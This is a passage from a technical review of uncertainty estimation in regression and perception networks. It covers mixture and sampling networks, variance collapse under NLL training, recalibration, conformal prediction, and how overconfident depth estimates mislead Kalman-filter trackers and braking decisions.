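Kelen and colleagues then tested an ensemble of sampling networks on nine standard datasets of numerical measurements, with about 300 to 46,000 rows each. They compared it with a Bayesian mixture network, which also accounts for epistemic uncertainty. The sampling networks had the better NLL on six datasets, mostly by small margins. Their calibration curves were close to the diagonal on seven. On the other two, they were underconfident even on the training data, which Kelen and colleagues attribute to poor training settings, such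 as too high a learning rate. This is some of the best direct evidence that single labels can produce calibrated distributions, though none of the datasets consists of images.

In the comparison, on a dataset of wine ratings with only six possible values, the mixture network had an NLL of −5.1 and the sampling networks 0.8. The mixture network had placed a very narrow peak on each rating. When labels repeat exact values, narrowing the peaks lowers NLL without limit, whatever the weights are. If all mirror labels were exactly 20 or 80, halving the width of both peaks would lower NLL by 0.69, while correcting the weights from 50–50 to 70–30 would lower it by 0.08. CRPS can't fall below 12.6 at this pixel, however narrow the peaks are.

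*Estimating Regression Predictive Distributions with Sample Networks* (Harakeh, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler design without random inputs. Its network, SampleNet, has a fixed set of outputs, for example 100, that serve as equally likely samples. It is trained on the energy score, a version of CRPS that also works for several quantities at once. Dividing by *n*² is correct here because the outputs are the whole distribution, not random draws from it.

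SampleNet also worked on images. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor depth images, it used 25 outputs per pixel and had a root-mean-square error of 0.376 metres, slightly lower than those of a mixture network and two networks that predict a single peak. Its predicted variance averaged 0.026 at object borders and 0.012 overall, both well below the other networks' figures. Harakeh and colleagues suggest that the other networks spread their predictions because they can't represent two depths at a border.

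Low variance does not show that a network has placed two peaks well, though. The mirror pixel has a variance of 756 whether a network predicts one broad curve or two narrow ones. The squared errors also suggest that SampleNet was overconfident. A calibrated network's average variance should equal its average squared error, which was about 0.14 here. If both figures are in metres, SampleNet's typical standard deviation was about 3.5 times too small. Its energy score was slightly worse than the others', although it was the only network trained on that score. However, the evidence is mixed, because a Gaussian NLL computed from its mean and variance was far better, at 1.4 compared with more than 7 for the other networks.

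### A generative stereo model

Each sample in these networks covers only one output. A generative model can produce a whole disparity map as one sample, which keeps neighbouring pixels consistent with each other. Tang, Damaraju and Zickler (2026), in *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?*, built such a model for stereo using diffusion, the method behind many image generators. The model starts from random noise and removes the noise in 50 steps, guided by the two photographs. It outputs a disparity map and a map of each pixel's distance to the nearest object boundary. Training uses one true pair of maps per scene and a denoising loss instead of NLL or CRPS.

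The scenes are simple, artificial arrangements of flat regular polygons with random colours, textures and depths. Tang and colleagues sampled ten disparity maps for each of 100 test scenes, then used the median at each pixel as the estimate and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. The standard deviation averaged 0.161 pixels at boundaries, more than five times the 0.029 elsewhere. Keeping only the half of the pixels with the lowest standard deviations cut the average error from 0.146 to 0.008 pixels. Keeping the half with the smallest true errors would have cut it to 0.005.

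This ranking is excellent, though it's probably easier to achieve in scenes where nearly all of the error is at a few sharp edges. But the model seems to be overconfident at edges by a factor of at least three, even though it locates them well. If the samples followed the true distribution, the true map would be like one more sample. Two independent draws from any distribution differ on average by at most 1.41 standard deviations, so a single sample's average error at boundaries should be no more than about 0.23 pixels. On the full set of 1,000 test scenes, the average error was 0.74 pixels.

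Tang and colleagues also built scenes with two correct answers. Two polygons of the same colour and disparity overlap, and either could be in front. The disparity map is the same in both cases, but the boundary map is different. Both versions appeared among 50 samples 56% of the time in scenes with little overlap, but only 15% of the time in scenes with the most overlap. Fifty samples would miss an answer with a probability of 5% only 8% of the time, so in many of these scenes the model gave one correct answer almost no probability.

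The model is also slow. Generating one sample for a small image of 128 × 128 pixels takes about 0.3 seconds, more than ten times as long as running an ordinary stereo network, and the uncertainty estimate needs ten samples. Tang and colleagues advise against using its uncertainty in safety-critical applications.

### Components that merge or go unused

A strictly proper loss ensures that the correct distribution has the lowest expected loss, but training may not find it, especially with a mixture. If two components are identical, they have the same responsibility for every label and get the same updates, so they never separate. Bian and colleagues made their four components by copying the original output layer, so they added a little random noise to each copy so that small differences could grow.

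Mixture components can also converge on the same peak later in training. On a traffic dataset with several likely answers per input, Harakeh and colleagues' mixture network predicted only a single peak. Its energy score was 117, compared with 12.6 for SampleNet (lower is better). The mixture could represent several peaks, so the failure was in the training.

Adding mixture components does not reliably reduce edge error. Bian and colleagues tried two, four, six and eight components on HiRoom, and a measure of edge error that also counts missing points was 36, 34, 37.5 and 44.5 millimetres respectively. They suspect larger mixtures are harder to train. Two components are enough for most edges, and on smooth surfaces one component usually has nearly all of the weight.

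### Winner-takes-all training

Self-driving cars have to predict where other vehicles will go. A car waiting at a junction might turn or drive straight on, but the recording shows only what it did, so there is again one label for several possible answers. Many forecasting networks output 64 candidate paths with a probability for each, and keep about five for planning.

To stop the candidates from merging, engineers usually train these networks with a winner-takes-all loss. This loss updates only the candidate closest to the recorded path and trains the network to raise that candidate's probability. In the mixture, the closest candidate gets a responsibility of 1 and the others get 0. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assignment makes the loss behave like K-means, which divides data into clusters and represents each by its mean.

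K-means covers the data well but often splits one cluster into several. Suppose a stereo network has four candidates and the road labels scatter evenly over 19, 20 and 21 pixels. Winner-takes-all training may place one candidate on each of these values and the fourth on the mirror, at 80 pixels. The three road candidates then get a probability of about 0.23 each, and the mirror candidate gets 0.3. Each probability is correct for its own group of labels, but a system that keeps only the most probable candidate would choose the mirror, even though the road has a total probability of 0.7.

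Wu and colleagues propose two corrections that leave the candidate paths unchanged during training. The first merges nearby candidates into weighted averages when the network is used. In the stereo example, this brings the road's probability back to 0.7. The second retrains only the part of the network that outputs the probabilities, using soft responsibilities instead of 1 and 0. This is one step of expectation-maximization, the standard method for fitting mixtures.

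They tested both on nuScenes, a driving dataset, with a forecasting network called Wayformer. The error is the distance in metres between the car's true final position and the closest of the five paths kept.

| How the five paths are chosen | Final error (m) |
|---|---|
| Five most probable candidates | 8.29 |
| The same, after retraining the probabilities | 5.70 |
| Merging the 64 candidates into five | 3.05 |
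| A network trained to output only five | 2.98 |

Merging helped more than retraining, and the stereo example suggests why. Retraining divides the labels more sensibly among the candidates, but it doesn't add up the probabilities of candidates that describe the same answer. If each candidate has a Gaussian width of 2 pixels, one soft step raises the probability of the candidate at 20 from 0.23 to 0.25, which is still below the mirror's 0.3.

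On the larger Waymo dataset, retraining cut Wayformer's error by only 6% and raised the share of cases in which all five paths missed from 70% to 76%. Merging raised that share by about the same amount, although it more than halved the average error.

None of these figures measures calibration. The error in metres uses the best of the five paths, regardless of the probability the network gave it. Wu and colleagues also report NLL for the five most probable paths on nuScenes, which is closer to a test of the probabilities. Retraining lowered it by 59% for Wayformer and by 32% for a second network, MTR-e2e. But Wayformer's NLL was still about 1,800 afterwards, which suggests that many true paths lay far outside the predicted widths.

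*Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) changes the training rule instead. Its network outputs the candidates in order, and training updates the first one that is close enough to the recorded path, rather than the closest one. This discourages duplicates, since a later copy of a good candidate gets no credit. An additional loss trains the network to rank the matching candidate above the others. *Mode-as-Sequence* presents this as a way to calibrate the confidences, but the ranking is correct whenever the road gets a higher confidence than the mirror, whether the two values are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01.

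## Why networks trained on sound losses are still overconfident, and how they are corrected

NLL and CRPS have their minimum at the true probabilities, yet networks trained on them are often overconfident on new images. This can happen because a large network memorises its training labels, because the assumed shape of the error distribution is wrong, or because the new images differ from the training images. Engineers usually correct the reported uncertainty after training, using labelled images that the network wasn't trained on. This can correct the size of the uncertainty, but it can't add an answer that the network never represented.

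### How the learned variance shrinks

A variance network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input and is usually trained with the Gaussian NLL. For a label *y*, the derivative of this loss is (μ − *y*) / σ² with respect to μ and (σ² − (*y* − μ)²) / 2σ⁴ with respect to σ². Over similar pixels, the derivative with respect to σ² averages to zero when σ² equals their mean squared error. The network therefore learns to predict the size of its errors on the training labels only.

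Suppose a network has fitted its training labels so closely that its typical error on them is 1 pixel, while its typical error on new images is 3 pixels. Training with this loss makes it report a standard deviation of 1 pixel. Its 90% interval therefore extends 1.64 pixels either side of the prediction and covers only 42% of new labels. The NLL on new images is 5.42, but would be 2.52 if the network reported 3 pixels.

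If a network can fit every training label exactly, training can push its predicted variance arbitrarily close to zero. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, point out that as the errors vanish, only the term that shrinks the variance remains in the gradient, and this term grows as the variance falls. One of their variance networks, which estimated people's ages from photographs, had an NLL of 27.4 on test images. Multiplying all its variances by one constant reduced this to 3.37. For a network predicting a molecular property, the same correction reduced the NLL from 281 to −1.94. The NLL changed much less for two networks trained on tables of numbers, probably because training had stopped before they could memorise the labels.

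*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in networks that estimate a 3D point for every pixel. These networks train on the confidence-weighted loss that VGGT uses, so one can convert their confidence into an expected error. Across seven networks and 13 datasets, actual errors were typically 2.4 times as large as expected.

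Deng and colleagues tested whether the networks had trained too briefly by resuming training of one of them, DUSt3R, on a dataset it had used before. Its errors fell from 2.79 times the expected size to 1.10 times after about 300 updates, then stayed between 0.91 and 1.12 times for ten more passes through the data. But a new confidence layer they trained for DUSt3R was calibrated on the training frames and overconfident on held-out frames. Longer training on the same images therefore doesn't help, because the loss has already reached its minimum on them.

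### Regions that training neglects

The derivative for the mean causes a different problem because it divides each error by the predicted variance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* with a very easy task, learning a sine wave of height 0.4 from labels with Gaussian noise of only 0.01. The network fitted the curve in 100,000 updates when trained on squared error, but still missed part of it after 10 million when trained on NLL.

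The NLL network first learned roughly a straight line, with a variance large enough to account for its errors. Then it began to follow the curve at one end, and the variance there shrank. Suppose the errors are now 0.01 in the well-fitted part and 0.2 in the rest, and each variance equals the squared error. A well-fitted point affects the predicted mean with strength 0.01 / 0.01² = 100, and a badly fitted one with strength 0.2 / 0.2² = 5. The point with 20 times the error has a twentieth of the influence, so training concentrates on the part that already fits well. Seitzer and colleagues compare this to hardly ever sampling the difficult points. In their example, the equivalent chance of drawing such a point fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

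The network isn't overconfident in the neglected part, where its large variance matches its large errors. But it models as noise something that it could have learned. In a second task, predicting how an object slides when pushed, the points that NLL training had neglected were the most important, because they captured the physical interactions.

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the loss at each point by σ²ᵝ. Training treats this factor as a fixed number, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. With β = 0 this is ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 the gradient for the mean is the same as for squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, for which the gradient for the mean divides each error by the standard deviation instead of the variance. In the example, both kinds of point then have a strength of 1. The weighting doesn't change the best mean and variance for any single input.

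With β = 0.5, the network learned the sine wave without difficulty, and the error on the sliding task fell by two thirds. On NYUv2, the indoor depth dataset, root-mean-square error improved slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the average log-likelihood worsened from −4.5 to −7.5. Training with plain squared error was about as accurate as training with β-NLL, with a root-mean-square error of 0.378.

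Jordahn and colleagues mostly didn't encounter this problem. Their ordinary NLL networks predicted about as accurately as networks trained without a variance, if training continued until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when NLL on validation data was best, before the mean had converged. The two sets of findings are consistent if neglect mainly affects networks that haven't yet fitted their training data, and vanishing variance mainly affects networks that have overfitted it.

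### Fitting the variance after training

One fix for the shrinking variance is to learn it from errors on data not used to train the mean. Jordahn and colleagues first train a network to predict only the mean, then freeze it. They run held-out examples through it and record the features in each internal layer. For each layer, they fit a weighted sum of the features, passed through softplus, to predict the variance of the errors. The final prediction is the average of the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean.

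They use the internal layers because the last one may lack the necessary information. If one feature of an input determines the mean and another determines only the noise, training a network to predict the mean does not require it to keep the second feature through to the last layer. In a follow-up test, though, a small neural network applied to the last layer could recover most of the information that a weighted sum had missed, so the information was usually still there.

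They compared their method with five others on 13 tasks, which covered ten molecular properties, the age photographs and two tabular datasets. For a fair comparison, they rescaled the other methods' variances on the same held-out data. Their method had the lowest average NLL on ten tasks, and β-NLL did better on the other three. Their method does not change the mean predictions, so these were as accurate as before. On one molecular property, their method needed just 200 held-out examples to beat the others, although the network had trained on roughly 100,000.

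None of these tasks involved depth or boxes. At the mirror pixel, the method could learn the right standard deviation of 27.5 pixels, but all its Gaussians would still be centred on 38.

### Wrong shapes and new conditions

Even a correct variance gives the wrong coverage if the errors don't have the assumed shape. Suppose 95% of errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, 5% are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and the network can't tell which pixels have the larger errors. The overall standard deviation is 2.4 pixels. An interval of one standard deviation either side of the prediction covers 95% of the labels instead of 68%, so the network looks underconfident. But 2.3% of errors exceed three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian, so reducing the predicted standard deviation to fix the first problem would make the second worse.

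New conditions matter more in practice. Deng and colleagues compared training scenes with unseen scenes from the same datasets. On the unseen scenes, errors grew from 1.38 to 2.34 times the expected size for the network MonST3R, and from 0.98 to 6.05 times for St4RTrack.

The conditions include how a system uses the output. On some datasets, training rescales each predicted scene before computing the error, so a scene that is uniformly too large adds no error. The confidence then doesn't account for errors of scale, which matter to a robot that needs distances in metres. For the network MASt3R on indoor scenes, counting these errors raised the ratio in the most confident groups of pixels from 1.1–2.1 to 2.5–5.9.

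Overconfidence is common but not universal. UniDepth v2, which is trained to predict the size of its own error directly, overestimated that error by a factor of 3 to 34.

### Rescaling the variance

The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by the same constant *a*. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues, 2026) sets *a*² to the average of (error / σ)² on a validation set, which minimises the Gaussian NLL on that set. For the network that reports a standard deviation of 1 pixel and has errors of 3 pixels, *a* is 3. The networks in the study, which predict the energies of molecules and materials, needed constants close to 1 after NLL training, so the variance doesn't always collapse.

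This guarantees only that the average squared error matches the variance on the validation set. If the errors are Gaussian and the conditions stay the same, coverage is right on new data, but only over the data as a whole.

Deng and colleagues tested several corrections, fitting each on half of a dataset's scenes and scoring it on the other half, except where noted in the table. The figures are medians. The last column is the share of scenes in which a nominal 90% interval covered 85 to 95% of the pixels.

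| Correction | Factor by which uncertainty is off | Coverage at nominal 90% | Scenes close to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 57% | 0% |
| One constant, fitted on the 12 other datasets | 1.46 | 91% | 11% |
| One constant for each dataset | 1.14 | 90% | 26% |
| Power law for each dataset | 1.11 | 91% | 33% |
| One constant for each scene, using that scene's labels | 1.00 | 91% | 87% |

The power law, which Deng and colleagues recommend, has two constants, so it can change small uncertainties by a different factor from large ones. This helps because the networks were most overconfident where they were most certain. But the power law still left two thirds of the scenes more than 5 points off. The last row shows that the right constant differs from scene to scene, and nobody can compute it without labels from that scene.

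Scaling also works badly when a peak is missing. For a network that outputs bins, the equivalent correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant *T* before the softmax. If the network gives the mirror pixel 0.99 at 20 and 0.01 at 80, a temperature of 5.4 restores the odds of 7 to 3. But if each of the other 94 bins has a probability of one in a million, the same temperature raises their combined probability to 84%. And if the bin at 80 started out no higher than the others, no temperature would raise it above them, because scaling preserves the order of the bins.

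### Isotonic recalibration

A more flexible correction replaces each predicted probability level with the frequency observed on held-out data. If only 67% of labels fall below the predicted 90th percentile, that point becomes the 67th percentile of the corrected distribution. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed this in 2018, using isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the data.

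If the held-out data consisted only of mirror pixels, the method would fit the stepped calibration curve described earlier, with jumps at the 26% and 94% levels. Applying this curve to the Gaussian centred on 38 would produce exactly the true distribution, with probability 0.7 at 20 and 0.3 at 80.

However, the same curve applies to every pixel. On a wall with a predicted disparity of 20 and a standard deviation of 1, the curve would create two false peaks, at about 19.3 and 21.5. In a realistic mixture, where most pixels lie on smooth surfaces, the curve stays close to the diagonal and barely changes the prediction for the mirror pixel.

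A more flexible correction can also overfit. Jordahn and colleagues used isotonic regression to map predicted variances to squared errors. On the age photographs, this gave an NLL of 3.86, worse than the 3.37 from a single constant.

In the largest comparison of such methods for regression, *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) trained three kinds of network on 57 tabular datasets, using proper losses such as NLL and CRPS. They conclude that the networks were miscalibrated on many of these datasets. The exact number is unclear. They write that most datasets had a p-value of zero, which would fail the test even after any correction for multiple testing, but also that only 11 of the 57 failed after such a correction.

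Dheur and Ben Taieb found that correcting the networks after training gave better calibration than adding a calibration term to the loss. But the added term often gave a better balance between calibration and CRPS or NLL, and combining the two methods brought no clear benefit. They also proved that isotonic-style recalibration, with a tiny change to the formula, is a special case of conformal prediction, so it has a guarantee of average coverage that scaling lacks.

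### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Ensembles and dropout address epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict 19, 20, 20, 21 and 25 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 21, and the sample variance of the predictions is 5.5. Adding each network's predicted variance of 1 gives 6.5, or a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels.

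An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation of a single network. Schäfer and colleagues study a version that needs less, in which the members share everything except the last layer. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this when the network is in use, so repeated runs on the same image give different outputs, and the spread of those outputs is the uncertainty estimate.

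Neither method guarantees coverage. If five networks trained on squared error have all learned the correct mean at the mirror pixel, they all predict 38 and their spread is zero. The spread reflects what the networks failed to learn from the data, so each network's own predictive distribution has to represent the ambiguity in the image. The spread can also be too small. *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) tested an ensemble on 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft blobs. When the ensemble's spread was used as a Gaussian standard deviation, the nominal 90% intervals covered 30.5% of pixels.

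### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming any shape for the errors. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, describe the usual procedure, which starts from a trained network and *n* labelled examples that it hasn't seen:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a label fits the prediction, such as the absolute error.
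2. Compute the score of each held-out example.
3. For 90% coverage, take the score in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new input, return every value whose score is no higher than this threshold.

With 999 held-out examples, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is within the threshold at least 90% of the time. When no two scores are equal, the coverage is also at most 90.1%, and both bounds hold however bad the network is.

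For the network with errors of 3 pixels, the threshold would be about 4.9 pixels, whatever standard deviation σ the network reports. Dividing each error by the reported σ before ranking gives intervals that are wider where σ is larger, with the same guarantee. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out and new examples wouldn't change their joint probability. On Jordahn and colleagues' 13 tasks, where this condition holds, two conformal methods covered 89.9% and 89.7% of labels with intervals meant to cover 90%.

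### One long interval or two short ones

The guarantee does not ensure that the resulting set is useful. That depends on the score. Suppose the held-out data consist of mirror pixels whose labels scatter around 20 and 80, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel around each. Each set below covers 90% of the labels.

| Prediction set | Total length (px) | Labels near 20 covered | Labels near 80 covered |
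|---|---|---|---|
| Interval centred on the mean, −4.4 to 80.4 | 85 | 100% | 67% |
| Shortest single interval, 18.4 to 80.9 | 62 | 94% | 80% |
| Two intervals, 18.4 to 21.6 and 78.4 to 81.6 | 6.6 | 90% | 90% |

For the cameras in the running example, the shortest single interval runs from 4.9 to 21.7 metres, and most of that range is empty air. The two short intervals cover 4.9 to 5.1 metres and 18.5 to 21.8 metres. Their misses are also split more evenly between the mirror and the road than those of the interval centred on the mean, which misses a third of the labels on the mirror, the nearer surface, and none of those on the road.

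The two short intervals come from scoring a label by its distance to the nearer of two predictions, a score suggested by an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The network must therefore predict both 20 and 80. A more general approach scores each value by its predicted density, and the set contains every value whose density is above some threshold. *CD-split and HPD-split* (2020) explains that methods restricted to intervals must include the unlikely region between two modes, while density-based sets can leave it out. Sampson and Chan (2024), in *Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions*, apply this idea to a density estimated from the network's errors. *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification* (2024) takes the density from a classifier, which suits networks that already predict bins.

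If the network gives a disparity of 80 pixels zero probability, the guarantee still holds, but the prediction set is useless. About 30% of the held-out labels then have zero density, so a 90% set has to include values with zero density, which means every disparity from 0 to 192. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026), which deals with outlining objects in images, concludes that conformal prediction can "certify but not overcome the limits of the underlying model". Its conformal sets of several candidate outlines raised the coverage of vehicles from 66.1% to 84.3%, because some alternatives captured cars that the top outline had missed.

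Even the good set, which contains both surfaces, doesn't indicate that one is more than twice as likely as the other. A 70% set could leave out the mirror altogether and still be valid.

### Coverage on average

The guarantee is much weaker for mirror pixels because they are rare in real images. In a set of 1,000 held-out pixels, for example, 950 might lie on smooth surfaces and 50 might be mirror pixels, where the network always predicts the road. Labels again scatter by 1 pixel. An interval of 1.64 pixels either side of the prediction covers 90% of the smooth pixels but only 63% of the mirror pixels, or 88.7% overall. Conformal prediction corrects the overall shortfall by widening every interval to 1.72 pixels either side. Overall coverage then reaches the guaranteed 90%, but coverage of the mirror pixels is only 64%, and the intervals still contain none of the labels at 80.

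Calibrating edge pixels as a separate group would give them their own guarantee, but it would make the intervals much longer and requires knowing the groups in advance. Deng and colleagues tried four published refinements that give more weight to calibration frames resembling the new one, and none of them brought more scenes close to 90% coverage. The network had similar confidence on the new frame and the frames that resembled it, but its errors differed in size.

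Calibration can also fail when it treats pixels as independent samples, because pixels from one photograph tend to be right or wrong together. *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting* therefore sets the stricter goal that no more than 10% of photographs should have less than 90% of their pixels covered. When the calibration pooled all pixels, 38.9% of photographs fell below 90% coverage, compared with 7.9% when it ranked whole photographs.

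### When the images change

Chenni and colleagues tested what happens when a network is calibrated on one kind of image and used on another. Their network estimates the position and orientation of a spacecraft from a single photograph by locating 11 known points on its body. Labelled images exist only as computer renderings, so the team calibrated the network on renderings and tested it on photographs of a model spacecraft under two kinds of laboratory lighting.

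| Calibration images | Nominal coverage | Soft light | Direct light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings | 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| Renderings | 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| Renderings made to look like the photographs | 90% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Renderings made to look like the photographs | 70% | 92.1% | 87.9% |

Sometimes no position fits all 11 points, so the method returns an empty set, which serves as a warning. But at the nominal 90% level under direct light, 18.1% of the photographs had what Chenni and colleagues call silent failures, in which the method returned an ordinary-looking set that didn't contain the true position.

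The remedy uses an image translation network to make the renderings look like the photographs. The translation doesn't move the spacecraft in the image, so the labels remain correct. This cut silent failures to about 3% at the 90% level but made the sets much larger. In two example photographs, the typical radius of the region around each point grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

The evidence that translated renderings restore coverage is only experimental, since measuring how closely their errors match those on real photographs requires labels for the photographs. The test was also favourable, because the translation network had learned from unlabelled photographs taken under the same lighting. At the nominal 95% level, the plain renderings already covered more than 96% of photographs in both kinds of light, slightly more than the translated ones did. That good result is hardly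 reassuring, because a small change in the threshold evidently has a very large effect on coverage.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) try to detect the change for each object and adjust that object's uncertainty. They used two detectors that draw 3D boxes around road users. One uses six cameras, and the other uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Both are variance networks that predict a Gaussian for each coordinate of a box's centre.

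Before a detector outputs a box, it represents the object as a list of 256 numbers. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted a density model to the lists of correctly detected objects in the training data. An object with an unusual list gets a low density, and the correction increases its predicted variance, up to a fixed limit. They fitted this correction on 40% of the validation images of nuScenes, the driving dataset, and tested it on the rest and on images with ten kinds of artificial damage, such as snow and changes in brightness.

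The table shows the average gap between nominal and observed coverage for the position of the box, in percentage points. Smaller is better.

| Method | Camera, normal | Camera, damaged | Lidar, normal | Lidar, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance network alone | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Scaling, separately for each class of object | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| The same, adjusted for density | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
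| Ensemble of six networks | 28.9 | not reported | 23.1 | not reported |
| Monte Carlo dropout, six runs | 35.9 | not reported | 31.6 | not reported |

Ordinary scaling works well on normal images but helps much less on damaged ones. Adjusting for density reduces the remaining gap by 6% for the camera detector and 23% for lidar. In another test, Beemelmanns and colleagues calibrated the camera detector in Boston and used it in Singapore, where the gap was 10.1 without correction, 8.6 with scaling and 8.4 with the density adjustment, so most of the improvement came from scaling.

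The method learns how strongly to react to unusual objects from normal images alone, so it has to extrapolate in heavy snow. The test also counts only objects that the detector found, which means objects the detector misses in the snow don't affect the score.

Ensembles and dropout did poorly partly because of the task. Each run produces its own list of boxes, and software has to match the boxes from different runs that belong to the same object. In crowded scenes it often merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers, which distorted both the average box and its spread.

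## What an overconfident estimate does in a deployed perception system

In a deployed system, other software uses the network's estimate to decide whether to brake, steer or grasp. Garg and colleagues give an example of an estimate that could lead to a wrong decision. A pedestrian stands 30 metres from the camera, in front of a wall at 70 metres. If a pixel on the pedestrian's outline is equally likely to show the pedestrian or the wall, averaging the two depths gives 50 metres, where there is no object. (Averaging the disparities would give 42 metres.) Both possible depths are 20 metres from this average, so an accurate standard deviation is 20 metres. An overconfident network might output 0.5 metres instead.

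### One bad reading in a Kalman filter

Many trackers combine readings over time with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of each object's position and a variance for that estimate. For every new image, the filter predicts where the object should be, then moves this prediction part of the way towards the new reading. For a single distance, the fraction it moves is

weight = *P* / (*P* + *R*),

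where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the stated variance of the reading. The filter never sees the image, so *R* is all it has to judge the reading by.

Suppose earlier images put the pedestrian at 30 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, so *P* is 4. The new reading is 50 metres.

| Stated error of the reading (m) | Weight of the reading | New estimate (m) | New standard deviation (m) |
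|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 48.8 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1% | 30.2 | 1.99 |

The overconfident reading moves the estimate by almost 19 metres and also reduces the filter's stated uncertainty. If the next reading is a correct 30 metres, again with a stated error of 0.5 metres, it lies 18.8 metres from the estimate. The standard deviation of the expected gap is about √(0.49² + 0.5²) = 0.7 metres, so the correct reading is 27 standard deviations away. If the filter accepts it anyway, the estimate falls to 39.7 metres, and it is still 31.8 metres after ten correct readings. These figures ignore the pedestrian's movement, but even allowing for 1 metre of movement between images, the gap is still about 15 standard deviations.

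Reporting an accurate standard deviation of 20 metres prevents the damage, but it discards most of the information in the pixel. Suppose the network instead reports two narrow peaks, at 30 and 70 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The earlier estimate rules out 70 metres, so a filter that accepts mixtures reaches the correct depth of 30 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.49 metres, the same certainty as the overconfident result.

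A tracker usually gets one position per object, computed from many pixels, so a single edge pixel rarely has this much influence. The example fits distant or half-hidden people better, since most of their pixels lie near an edge. Some trackers also ignore the network's uncertainty. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) notes that many existing trackers assume the same measurement noise for every detection, and instead raises the assumed noise when the detector's confidence falls. If the assumed noise is constant, the network's overconfident variance doesn't affect the tracker, but the tracker is still overconfident about its worst measurements.

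### Outlier gates

Most trackers use a gate to reject absurd readings. The gate divides the gap between the reading and the prediction by the gap's expected size, and rejects the reading if the result, called the Mahalanobis distance, exceeds a limit such as 3. The first bad reading is 20 metres from the prediction. If its stated error is 0.5 metres, that is 9.7 standard deviations, so the gate rejects it and the estimate stays at 30. If the stated error is accurate, 20 metres is only one standard deviation, so the reading passes the gate but has almost no effect on the estimate.

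The gate needs a good earlier estimate, however. If the pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van and the first reading is 50 metres, the track starts there. As is typical, the tracker in *Distributed Kalman--Consensus Filtering with Adaptive Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) starts new tracks from unmatched detections, with a large initial variance, and deletes a track after several steps without a match. The large variance helps the track accept the correct readings at 30 metres that follow. A tracker that started with the network's 0.5 metres instead would reject those readings and start a second track from them, while the false track survived for a few more images.

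Understated variances also cause a gate to reject good readings. Suppose a settled track has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and each reading has a stated error of 0.5 metres but a true error of 2 metres. A gate of 3 standard deviations then accepts readings within 1.75 metres of the track and rejects at least 38% of good readings. If the stated errors were right, it would reject 0.3%. An engineer can widen the gate, but it then accepts more bad readings.

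The same thing happens between cameras. If two cameras' position estimates for one pedestrian are 3 metres apart, and each has a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the gap is 4.2 times the standard deviation of the difference between them, and the system may register two people.

### Boxes, brakes and grippers

Before tracking, a detector usually draws a 3D box around each object. Edge pixels with averaged depths form a trail of points from the pedestrian towards the wall, and Garg and colleagues warn that a box around the whole trail would badly misrepresent the scene. A detector trained on pedestrians is unlikely to draw a box 20 metres long, but the trail can still shift the box. If a tenth of the points lie at 50 metres and the rest at 30, their mean depth is 32 metres and their median is 30.

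Garg and colleagues replaced the depth network in a car detector called Pseudo-LiDAR++ with their own, which returns the most probable depth instead of the mean. On KITTI's moderately difficult cars, average precision (a combined measure of missed cars and false alarms) rose from 42.4% to 44.9%. A second detector, DSGN, improved from 52.2% to 54.2%. The gains came from more accurate depth. Neither detector used the network's uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't test calibration.

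For braking, the size of the error matters less than how long it lasts. A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 28 metres to stop, so it can just avoid a pedestrian 30 metres away. If the estimated distance is 48.8 metres, the planner appears to have about 20 metres to spare. If it delays braking by another half second, or five images at ten per second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h.

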